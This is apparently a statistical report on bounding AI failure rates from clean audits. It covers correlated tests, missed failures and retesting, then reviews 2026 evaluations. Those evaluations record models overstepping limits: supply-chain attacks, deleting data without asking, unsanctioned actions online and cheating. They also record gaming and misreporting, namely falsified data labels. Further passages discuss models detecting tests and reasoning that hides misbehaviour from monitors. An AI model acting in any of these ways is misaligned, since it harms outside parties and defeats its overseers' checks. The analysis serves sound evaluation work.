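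Without strong prior evidence, an auditor can't confidently predict that even an ordinary system will run without failure for many more uses than were tested. Under a uniform prior, a system that has passed 3,000 cases has a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000 uses without a failure, and a 0.3% chance of completing the next million. An owner who expects a million uses should plan for some failures, unless other evidence shows that the system is much better than the test could establish.

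### How far one result can move belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs shows how to use the limits of testing to plan AI evaluations. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between the hypotheses of elevated and acceptable risk under a fixed testing budget. When evaluators use a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence for safety that the test can provide.

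Kaur mostly compares a harm rate with half that rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the odds in favour of a rate of 0.5% over 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, but the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence for the lower rate only when the harm is relatively common.

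Seeing no failures in 3,000 cases is 4.5 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.05% as it is if the rate is 0.1%. Even exactly one failure in 3,000 cases favours 0.05% by a factor of 2.2, because a rate of 0.1% would produce three failures on average.

The required factor depends on the prior odds and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and considers the two hypotheses equally likely before testing. A clean test then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Under Kaur's comparison, this takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

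If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a test with no failures can't double the odds that the system is safe enough for harms rarer than about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare, since the rates of the most dangerous ones are largely unmeasured. For any harm that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

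Skilled attackers can test a model much better than a fixed list of prompts can. In an illustration with invented numbers, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

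Evaluators therefore need to know how often a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur says that laboratories almost never report the first rate, though they could measure it on a model known to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate because it requires models already known to be acceptable. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries.

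The most a test can shift the odds depends on which two hypotheses are compared. The 3,000 clean cases multiply the odds of a 0.05% failure rate against a 0.1% rate by 4.5. The factor is 14.9 for 0.01% against 0.1%, and 20 for a system that never fails against 0.1%, which is the largest factor a clean audit of this size can produce for any rate against 0.1%. This limit is why the conservative method can't give high confidence to an assessor who starts with little. If her only stated belief is a 10% chance that the system is very safe, her guaranteed confidence in the 0.1% limit can't exceed 69%, even if "very safe" means that the system never fails.

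### Confidence in a whole safety case

A decision rarely depends on a failure rate alone. Companies are considering safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a probability on the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks.

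Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases that treats confidence as a degree of belief in the top-level claim. An assessor assigns a probability to each basic element of the argument, then combines the probabilities. They tried two ways of doing this on a small part of the case, whose seven elements all had to hold. One multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes that the elements are independent. The other adds the doubts about each element, just as an auditor can add the error rates of several confidence bounds.

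For 95% confidence in the overall claim, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each element, whether they multiply the confidences or add the doubts. With 95% confidence in each element, multiplying gives 70% overall and adding the doubts leaves 65%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be harder still for a full safety case, which has many more elements.

This would be hard to achieve in the audit. If one of the seven elements were "θ is at most 0.1%", an assessor would be about 99.3% confident in it after 3,000 clean cases only if they had already been 90% confident that θ was at most 0.01%. The other six elements might concern things that nobody can test 3,000 times, such as what attackers will be able to do next year.

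Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible numbers. They wanted estimates that outsiders could reproduce, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and then revise them after seeing each other's reasons. They replaced the experts with language models. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. Models with similar training may share the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the estimate is correct.

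The final percentage can also confuse readers, because the claim it applies to may contain a probability of its own. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the confidence of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sun come true 19 times in 20, and who can therefore say with 95% confidence that it will be sunny tomorrow. The forecaster has a long record of checked forecasts, but safety cases for advanced AI have hardly any record yet.

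The 99.3% requirement applies when every element must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that it might be lower when several independent lines of argument support the same claim. They also think the exercise is worthwhile even if nobody trusts the final number, because estimating each element shows which doubts matter most.

### Do priors invite bias?

A company that wants approval has an obvious reason to choose a high π, since arguing for a higher prior may well be cheaper than running thousands of tests. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence that θ is at most 0.01% needs no tests to claim 95% confidence in a limit of 0.1%, and one who starts with 90% confidence needs only 830. The ordinary confidence bound doesn't use a prior, so everyone who applies the same rule to the same clean audit gets 0.0998%.

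Honest assessors can be overconfident too. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses that give extremely low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that his point is not about human wickedness. If that is right, a high prior deserves suspicion even when it comes from a careful, honest team.

The usual reply is that people who reject priors make the same assumptions without stating them. An official who reads "95% confident" as a 95% probability that the system meets the limit has assumed a prior, perhaps without knowing it. If the only prior belief she can defend is how likely the failure rate is to be 0.01% or lower, the conservative formula requires that probability to be at least 56% to justify the 95%. Other experts can dispute that figure only if it is written down.

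Even specialists sometimes give such a probability without stating the prior it depends on. In a paper about stating prior beliefs carefully, Bishop and colleagues write that 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%, and explain in brackets that there is only a 0.01 probability that the rate is higher. That is correct under a uniform prior, but they don't mention one at that point.

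The reply answers only part of the objection, because a written assumption can still be wrong, and a precise-looking 99.3% may impress readers who never ask where the 90% came from. The reply is most convincing when the company doesn't make the final decision on π. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning outsiders to find flaws in a safety case, and the prior is an obvious thing for them to challenge. Kaur asks evaluators to publish their prior odds with the results. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the prior easier to challenge, because critics have only two numbers to dispute and can replace them with their own.

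A regulator who only wants to limit how often bad systems pass can avoid the argument over priors by using the confidence bound, which doesn't require one. The official deciding about one system needs a prior, but she doesn't have to accept the company's. If the company claims 90% prior confidence and she thinks its evidence supports no more than 50%, the probability that the system is safe enough after 3,000 clean cases is 94% instead of 99.3%. She can then ask for another 270 clean cases, which would raise the probability to 95%.

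## Does a bound from testing apply to the system in use?

The first 3,000 cases and the 270 extra ones help the official only if they provide evidence about the system that people will actually use. Every reading of the 0.0998% bound, with or without a prior, takes (1 − θ)^3000 as the chance of a clean audit. That formula assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the real operational profile, that the system doesn't change, and that every verdict is correct. No audit of a chatbot meets all these conditions exactly. Sometimes the auditors can work out how much higher the bound should be to account for a departure from them, but some departures leave no useful bound.

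### Thirty prompts, a hundred runs each

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so auditors can reach 3,000 cases by running 30 prompts 100 times each. If the prompt alone decides whether the system fails, though, all 100 runs of a prompt end the same way, and the audit contains only 30 independent results. The 95% upper bound is then

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

instead of 0.1%. A system that fails on one prompt in 20 would pass this audit 21% of the time.

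Chance usually plays some part as well. Suppose some prompts are vulnerable, meaning that the system fails on a fixed share of their runs, and that it never fails on the others. The bound after 3,000 clean runs depends on that share:

| Share of runs that fail on a vulnerable prompt | 95% upper bound on θ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

A test with no failures doesn't show which row applies. Auditors don't need to know this if they draw 3,000 different prompts at random and run each one once, because the bound is then 0.0998% in every row.

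The lower rows are plausible. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Another model kept converting a cup of water into 16 teaspoons, although the question only asked about a ratio of sugar to water. Versions with a single cup in the ratio produced 86% of its failures on that problem.

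Running a prompt repeatedly shows how often it leads to a failure, which is what Broadwater wanted to know about a set of roughly 90 prompts. But if the prompt alone determines whether the system fails, auditors cannot use 90 prompts to support a bound below 3.3% on the failure rate for prompts outside the set, however many times they run each one.

### Failures that come in bursts

Different prompts can still give related results if something carries over from one case to the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives the example of a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. An early error can also corrupt a program's internal state and cause later errors.

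The paper uses a model with one extra number, λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean cases becomes

(1 − θ) × (1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ))^(n−1)

which reduces to the usual formula when λ equals θ. If λ is 50%, failures come in bursts of two on average. A system with a θ of 0.1% then passes 3,000 cases 22% of the time instead of 5%, and the upper bound doubles to 0.2%. If λ is 90%, the average burst has ten failures, the system passes 74% of the time, and the bound is 0.99%. The same number of failures, packed into fewer bursts, is easier for a test to miss.

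Assessors can't distinguish a low θ from a high λ using a clean audit alone, because either makes a run without failures more likely. The paper's method therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference that takes into account how strongly assessors doubt independence. In the worst case, θ is above the limit but λ is 100%, so a system that starts by succeeding keeps succeeding however long it is tested. A good but imperfect system with independent failures would eventually fail. A very long clean run is therefore evidence for the worst case, and successful tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. Something similar can happen in real audits if the test cases are too easy or the checking procedure overlooks failures.

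The decline doesn't happen if the system might have no faults at all, as engineers sometimes argue for a simple reactor protection system, but there is still a limit on the confidence that testing can guarantee. Suppose an assessor starts with 70% confidence that there are no faults and 10% confidence that outcomes are positively correlated. By the paper's formula, no number of clean tests can raise her guaranteed confidence above 87.5%. To reach 95%, she would need evidence from outside the test that reduces the 10% to less than 3.7%.

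A few failures can help an assessor gain confidence. If a car fails once and then drives on safely, its outcomes are evidently not all bound to be the same, and with enough further driving the assessor's confidence can approach 100%, which it may never do if the car has a clean record.

The effect of assuming that tests are independent varies widely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a reactor protection system and warned that the assumption can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". The later paper concludes that it sometimes makes little or no difference. Auditors of a chatbot can remove one obvious cause of dependence by starting a new conversation for every case. But if users hold long conversations, a failure in the tenth reply may depend on the first nine, and the auditors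 should count each whole conversation as one test.

### The wrong mix of cases

Results from independent test cases are still misleading if the cases come from the wrong operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by reweighting, which means multiplying the accuracy for each animal by its share in real use and adding the results.

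Reweighting also works for a clean audit, but it gives a looser bound when the test mix differs from real use. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask about medicine, but only 300 of the 3,000 test cases do. In the worst case, all the system's failures are in medical questions, where the failure rate could be as high as 0.99% given 300 clean cases. Since those questions make up half of use, the overall bound is 0.50%. As a rule of thumb, auditors can divide each type's share of use by its number of test cases, take the largest result and multiply it by three. If the test has the same mix as real use, this gives the usual 0.1%.

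If an audit didn't test a type of input, the bound has to allow for the system failing on every input of that type. For example, if the bound is 0.1% for the languages tested and 2% of users write in a language that the audit left out, the bound for all users is about 2.1%.

These corrections need the shares in real use, which auditors can estimate from logs if the system is already running. For a new system, someone has to model them. Wiesbrock proposes modeling them with a structured list of operating conditions, using obstacle detection for driverless trains as an example. Engineers enter how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, for example that summer is usually warmer than winter. Algorithms then complete the joint distribution, from which testers can draw representative cases. The method makes the assumed distribution explicit and easier to dispute, but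 the engineers' entries can still be wrong.

### Looking for failures on purpose

If failures cluster in a small region of the inputs, most cases in a representative test will fall outside it. Importance sampling tests extra cases from the suspect region, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by the probability of that input in real use divided by its probability in the test. If a type of request makes up 1% of use and 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

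Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn this into an upper bound with guaranteed coverage. They take a share α of the cases from the suspect region and the rest from the normal profile, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With N cases and a permitted error of β, the bound is

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

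where Z is the average of the weighted failures and V is their variance. In a simulated drone flight, they used a million cases and a β of one in a million. Their bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the ordinary binomial method and a true rate of about 1.37%. In a second example, about a car braking behind another, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to the number of tests. With ordinary sampling it shrank only with the square root of that number.

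The formula is much less useful for an audit that finds no failures, because the last term remains even though Z and V are zero. With 3,000 cases, an α of 15% and a β of 5%, the bound is 0.34%, more than three times the ordinary one. Importance sampling measures failures well when the auditors find some. If they find none, they have used some of their test cases on inputs that users seldom submit. Both simulated systems failed about once in 100 cases, so the experiments don't show how the method performs at failure rates of one in 1,000 or below.

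The assurance company DNV, where one of the researchers works, explains the method for engineers in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. DNV stresses that the guarantee holds only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the normal profile is right. Testing more cases does not ensure either condition.

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. "Five nines" in their title means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Their program starts with random versions of a maths problem, checks which ones the model gets wrong, and uses the names and numbers from those versions more often in the next batch. After ten rounds it estimates the failure rate from weighted results. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer test questions than random sampling for an equally narrow interval. Most reductions were much smaller, often between twofold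 and tenfold, and there was hardly any reduction where failures were widely spread.

The method distinguished models that would look equal on ordinary scores. On one problem, the small OpenAI model failed on 0.025% of versions and a specialized maths model on 0.061%. A version counted as a failure only when the most common answer among 16 attempts was wrong, so these rates apply to a system that chooses its answer by vote, not to one that answers once.

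Two details limit what an auditor can conclude from this. First, Kim and colleagues report savings only for settings in which their 99% intervals contained the true rate 98% to 100% of the time. They could check this because they had already computed answers to all the versions, which an auditor wouldn't have. Second, when a model made no errors in a million questions, they used the ordinary exact interval instead, which had an upper limit of 0.00053%.

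### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A clean audit records only that each prompt passed, though some prompts may have been much more likely to fail than others. Running each prompt repeatedly can reveal these differences. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

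To make a forecast, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare each score is. The points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to estimate how bad the worst of 10,000 or 90,000 prompts is likely to be. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line, but only far enough out in the tail, and nobody can be sure that a small test reaches that far.

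The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one response among many would contain a specific harmful answer. From 1,000 requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

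These forecasts are not confidence bounds, because no rule guarantees how often they will be high enough. But a company about to go from 3,000 tests to a million uses can still learn things from them that a clean record would not show. For example, a prompt that produced a harmful answer in 2% of repeated runs is a warning, even if its single run in the audit was clean.

Estimating how likely a request is to produce a failure can take many runs. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of one fixed answer directly from the model. When they instead counted any response containing a telltale keyword, they needed 100 to 500 runs of each request.

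### Failures that nobody notices

A failure counts only if the human or model that grades the responses recognizes it. If a grader misses 20% of failures at random, a system with failure rate θ will have failures recorded at a rate of 0.8θ. The 0.0998% bound then applies to 0.8θ, so the bound on θ is 0.0998%/0.8, or about 0.125%.

The 20% is an estimate too. Suppose the auditors give the grader 30 responses that they know to be failures, and it catches them all. They can then be 97.5% confident that it catches at least 88.4% of such failures. The 97.5% bound from the clean audit is 0.123%, and dividing this by 0.884 gives 0.139%. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, and 0.139% is a 95% bound that allows for both uncertainties.

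This works only if the 30 known failures resemble the ones the audited system produces. A grader that doesn't know a drug's maximum dose will pass every overdose of it, so no number of passed cases can bound how often the system recommends one. If the grader and the system are built on the same model, they may well share such a gap in knowledge.

Graders also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags one good response in 1,000 would flag at least one response in 95% of 3,000-case audits of a system that never fails. People can remove these false alarms by reviewing every flagged response. To find failures the grader missed, they also have to review a random sample of the responses that passed.

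Sometimes there is no clear fact to record about whether a system's action was needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can interrupt a driverless car's plan. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that it needed to brake. Someone has to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the simulation.

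They mainly ask what an assessor loses when the records give the number of failures but not their types. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. If the monitor then fails after about 900 billion correct decisions, an analysis that accounts for the type of failure requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that ignores it.

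This is because a good monitor might almost never make this particular kind of mistake, in which case seeing it even once is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes it, her guaranteed confidence drops to zero and stays there. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. They assume that the records contain every failure and label it correctly, so their result doesn't account for a careless grader's errors.

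### Testing again after a fix

A system that fails its audit is usually repaired and audited again. Suppose the failure rate is just above 0.0998% and the repairs have no effect. Each fresh set of 3,000 cases has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of five rounds shows none is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

Auditors can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the rounds. With five rounds planned, each gets 1%, and showing a failure rate of at most 0.1% takes 4,603 clean cases instead of 2,995. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the first can get 2.5% and each later round half as much as the one before. The first round then needs 3,688 clean cases, and each later round needs about 693 more than the one before. Across all rounds, the chance of passing a version whose failure rate is above 0.1% is at most 5%, whether or not the repairs work.

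All this requires new test cases in every round. Engineers who have seen a failure can train the model on the prompt that caused it, and Kim and colleagues suggest doing this with the inputs their search finds. The training may be an excellent fix, but passing the same prompts afterwards is little evidence of how the model will handle others.

Extending a single test causes a milder version of the problem. An auditor who finds one failure in 2,995 cases might continue to 4,742, because one failure in 4,742 gives the same 95% bound of 0.1% as no failures in 2,995. If θ is 0.1%, her chance of passing the system at either point is 7.6% rather than 5%. If she is willing to keep extending the test indefinitely, she will almost certainly pass the system eventually.

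Some bounds stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. She can build one by imagining a bet against the claim that θ is 0.1% or more. She starts with £1, and every clean case multiplies her money by 0.9999/0.999, while every failure divides it by ten. If θ is exactly 0.1%, the game is fair, and if θ is higher, she loses on average. In either case, the chance that her money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever rule she uses for stopping. She can therefore reject the claim as soon as she has £20, with at most a 5% chance of error.

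She gets there after 3,327 cases if none fail, and each failure along the way adds about 2,560. This modest amount of extra testing lets her stop or continue at will. She can get a bound, instead of a verdict on one limit, by playing a separate game for every possible failure rate and reporting the highest rate she hasn't yet rejected. One version, which spreads its bets evenly over all failure rates, gives a bound of 0.37% after 3,000 clean cases. In at least 95% of tests, a bound of this kind never falls below θ, so a company can recalculate it daily from live use.

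### Changes after the audit

The bound applies to the version that the auditors tested. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. If an update changes only one component, auditors may still be able to bound the new failure rate. For example, if a new search tool handles 0.5% of requests and the rest of the system works exactly as before, the bound rises from 0.1% to at most 0.6%, even if the new tool always fails. Retraining the model can change every response, so there is no similar limit on how much worse the system may have become. A monitoring bet also has to start again from £1, because money won on the old version is not evidence about the new one.

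What users ask for also changes, sometimes because of what they learn about the system. Suppose a chatbot always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 0.01% of use. It has a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-case audit, and its failure rate of 0.01% is well within the limit. If someone then posts the request online and it grows to 2% of use, the failure rate rises to 2% without any change to the software.

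An attacker can succeed with a request that rarely works. One that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. Jones and colleagues make the same point about the dangerous substances in their study, where the risk over many attempts can be high even when no single request is reliable. They assume in their forecasts that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for future work. A failure rate averaged over ordinary use is the wrong measure of the risk from someone who chooses inputs to cause a failure. To assess that risk, auditors need to know how often skilled attackers succeed within a realistic budget.

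Finally, the test itself may alter the behaviour it measures. A language model's response can depend on anything in its input, including signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a tool that returns dummy data. If such signs prevent 80% of the failures that would occur in real use, the bound for real use would be five times the test bound, or 0.50%. If they prevent all of them, an audit that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, however many cases it contains.

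The 80% would be very hard to measure, because auditors would need to know how often the system fails when nothing suggests a test. Comparing the audit with a random sample of real conversations is probably the best check, though a serious failure may be too rare to appear in either. Even without any such effect, the format of a test can matter. Jones and colleagues also use multiple-choice questions to forecast how often a model would choose options such as avoiding a shutdown, and they caution that its choices might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

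### How far a wider bound can go

When auditors can quantify each departure, they can combine the corrections. Suppose testing runs for up to five rounds, failures come in bursts of two, and the grader misses 20% of them. Allowing for five rounds raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.15%, allowing for bursts doubles it to 0.31%, and allowing for missed failures raises it to 0.38%. To support the original limit of 0.1%, the auditors would need about 11,500 clean cases instead of 2,995. Grading that many cases by hand is expensive, but it is feasible for many automated audits.

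Auditors need evidence from outside the clean audit to estimate each of these numbers. Test prompts with known failures can show how much a grader misses, logs can show which requests are common, and earlier versions may show whether failures come in bursts. Where no such evidence exists, as with a type of failure that the grader can't recognize, a retrained model or a determined attacker, the only safe correction is to raise the bound to 100%. To lower it, the auditors would have to improve the grader, test the new model or hire attackers of their own, because testing more cases of the same kind would not help.

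## How do AI audits report failure rates, and how should they word them?

A reader can correct a bound for missed failures or repeated prompts only if the audit report gives the necessary numbers, the most basic of which are the counts of failures and trials. In 2026, published tests of the most advanced AI models sometimes gave both counts and sometimes only a percentage.

### Failure rates published in 2026

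In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a document describing the developer's safety tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation built from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each earlier conversation but had Astra write a new final turn, which an automated monitor then graded. The monitor flagged 34 of these turns for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags on the same tasks.

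The card also contains results from Apollo Research, an outside testing group. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra tried to slip malicious code into someone else's open-source software in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two rates as 29.2%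 and 6.3%.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in another AISI test, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs of a set of hacking tasks. AISI also disclosed that an AI agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a different exercise. In December, two Astra models took over AISI's hardest practice network, Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

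The last column of this table gives exact two-sided 95% intervals, which follow from the counts if all runs are independent:

| Test | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flags, Astra on staff coding tasks | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| False labels, Astra, ordinary prompt | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| False labels, Astra, harm explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.018% |
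| Cheating, GPT-5.4 | 67 of 475 | 14.1% | 11.1% to 17.6% |
| Unsanctioned action, several models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |
| Zero Energy taken over, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

### What the intervals leave out

AISI's rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol allow only a rougher calculation. The testers ran each of 90 to 100 scenarios five times, which suggests 450 to 500 runs per model. If 450 runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 25% to 34% for Astra and 4% to 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But five runs of the same scenario probably have similar outcomes. In the extreme case, where all five always have the same outcome, there are only 90 independent results, and the intervals widen to about 20% to 39% and 2% to 14%. They still don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for Astra's higher rate.

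The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. AISI told the model that wrote the scenarios which kinds of situation were likely to provoke attacks, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49.

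OpenAI's card, published three weeks before AISI's report, gives results from an earlier round of this evaluation, with failures in 60 of 499 runs, or 12% (95% interval 9% to 15%). AISI's later figure of 29% is far outside that interval. Souly and colleagues made the simulation more realistic after early testing, and the two rounds may have counted different actions as failures. A 95% interval covers only chance variation within one test, so it could not account for either change.

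The 34 flags show a similar problem in a very large sample. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.083%, which is below a limit of 0.1%. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If the monitor misses more than about one severe action in six, the bound rises above 0.1%. The less revealing reasoning could also explain some of the drop from 73 flags to 34. Sampling error alone gives OpenAI's figure of 53% fewer flags an interval of roughly 30% to 70%, assuming the flags for the two models are independent.

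In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days to test it, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. The 20,000 clean runs also came from a single simulated task, so they give a tight bound on the failure rate for that task but little evidence about others.

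Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, but the pooled rate of 8.2% doesn't describe any particular model, because 17 of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The cheating rates are reported separately for each model, at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. If each model had about 475 runs, though, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

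In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Leaving that run out seems fair, but in so small a sample it raises the lower end of the interval to 72%, from 62% if the run is counted as unsuccessful. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists, among AISI's many caveats, the lack of any human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A British cybersecurity official also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

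Failure rates of zero are the hardest to interpret when they are reported without the number of runs. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target in a set of very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI's discussion of the result doesn't give the number of runs. The 95% upper bound on Astra's rate would be 3% with 100 runs and 0.3% with 1,000. In a separate test of office tasks, Astra disrupted services in 0.0% of runs without a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% with the policy. The policy probably did not make Astra more disruptive, so the 0.0% was more likely luck than a true rate of zero.

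OpenAI reports 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out of its safety rules. It also warns that a zero result in the planted-target test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. If OpenAI had reported the number of runs alongside the zero, readers could have judged how strongly the warning applies.

### What guidance asks for

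The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has produced guidance on both the statistics and the conduct of AI evaluations. Its statistical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends stating the statistical model explicitly. NIST also observes that when evaluators simply average all the scores, it may be unclear which questions the average is meant to describe.

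The report compares averaging with generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from the questions. This would help an auditor who has run 30 prompts 100 times each see whether the results behave more like 3,000 independent trials or like 30. It would not help after an audit that found no failures, because the results would not vary.

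A companion draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run automated benchmark tests. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST described them as preliminary and asked for comments by the end of March 2026.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score or a qualitative label, so a company can comply without publishing a confidence bound. The code also asks for a safety margin that allows for the limits of the tests.

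*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to companies' confidential information and having them publish reports with a standard structure, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The reports would list each finding's assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and a finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped holding. For the 3,000-case audit, the conditions might be that the model, its filters and the mix of users stay the same.

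Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are easy to confuse with confidence levels. Assurance levels describe how deeply auditors have looked and how much they relied on the company's word. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The same 95% bound could appear in a report at any of the four levels. A careful report would state both the bound and the assurance level, because a company that chose which 3,000 conversations the auditors saw could make the bound invalid even though the calculation stayed the same.

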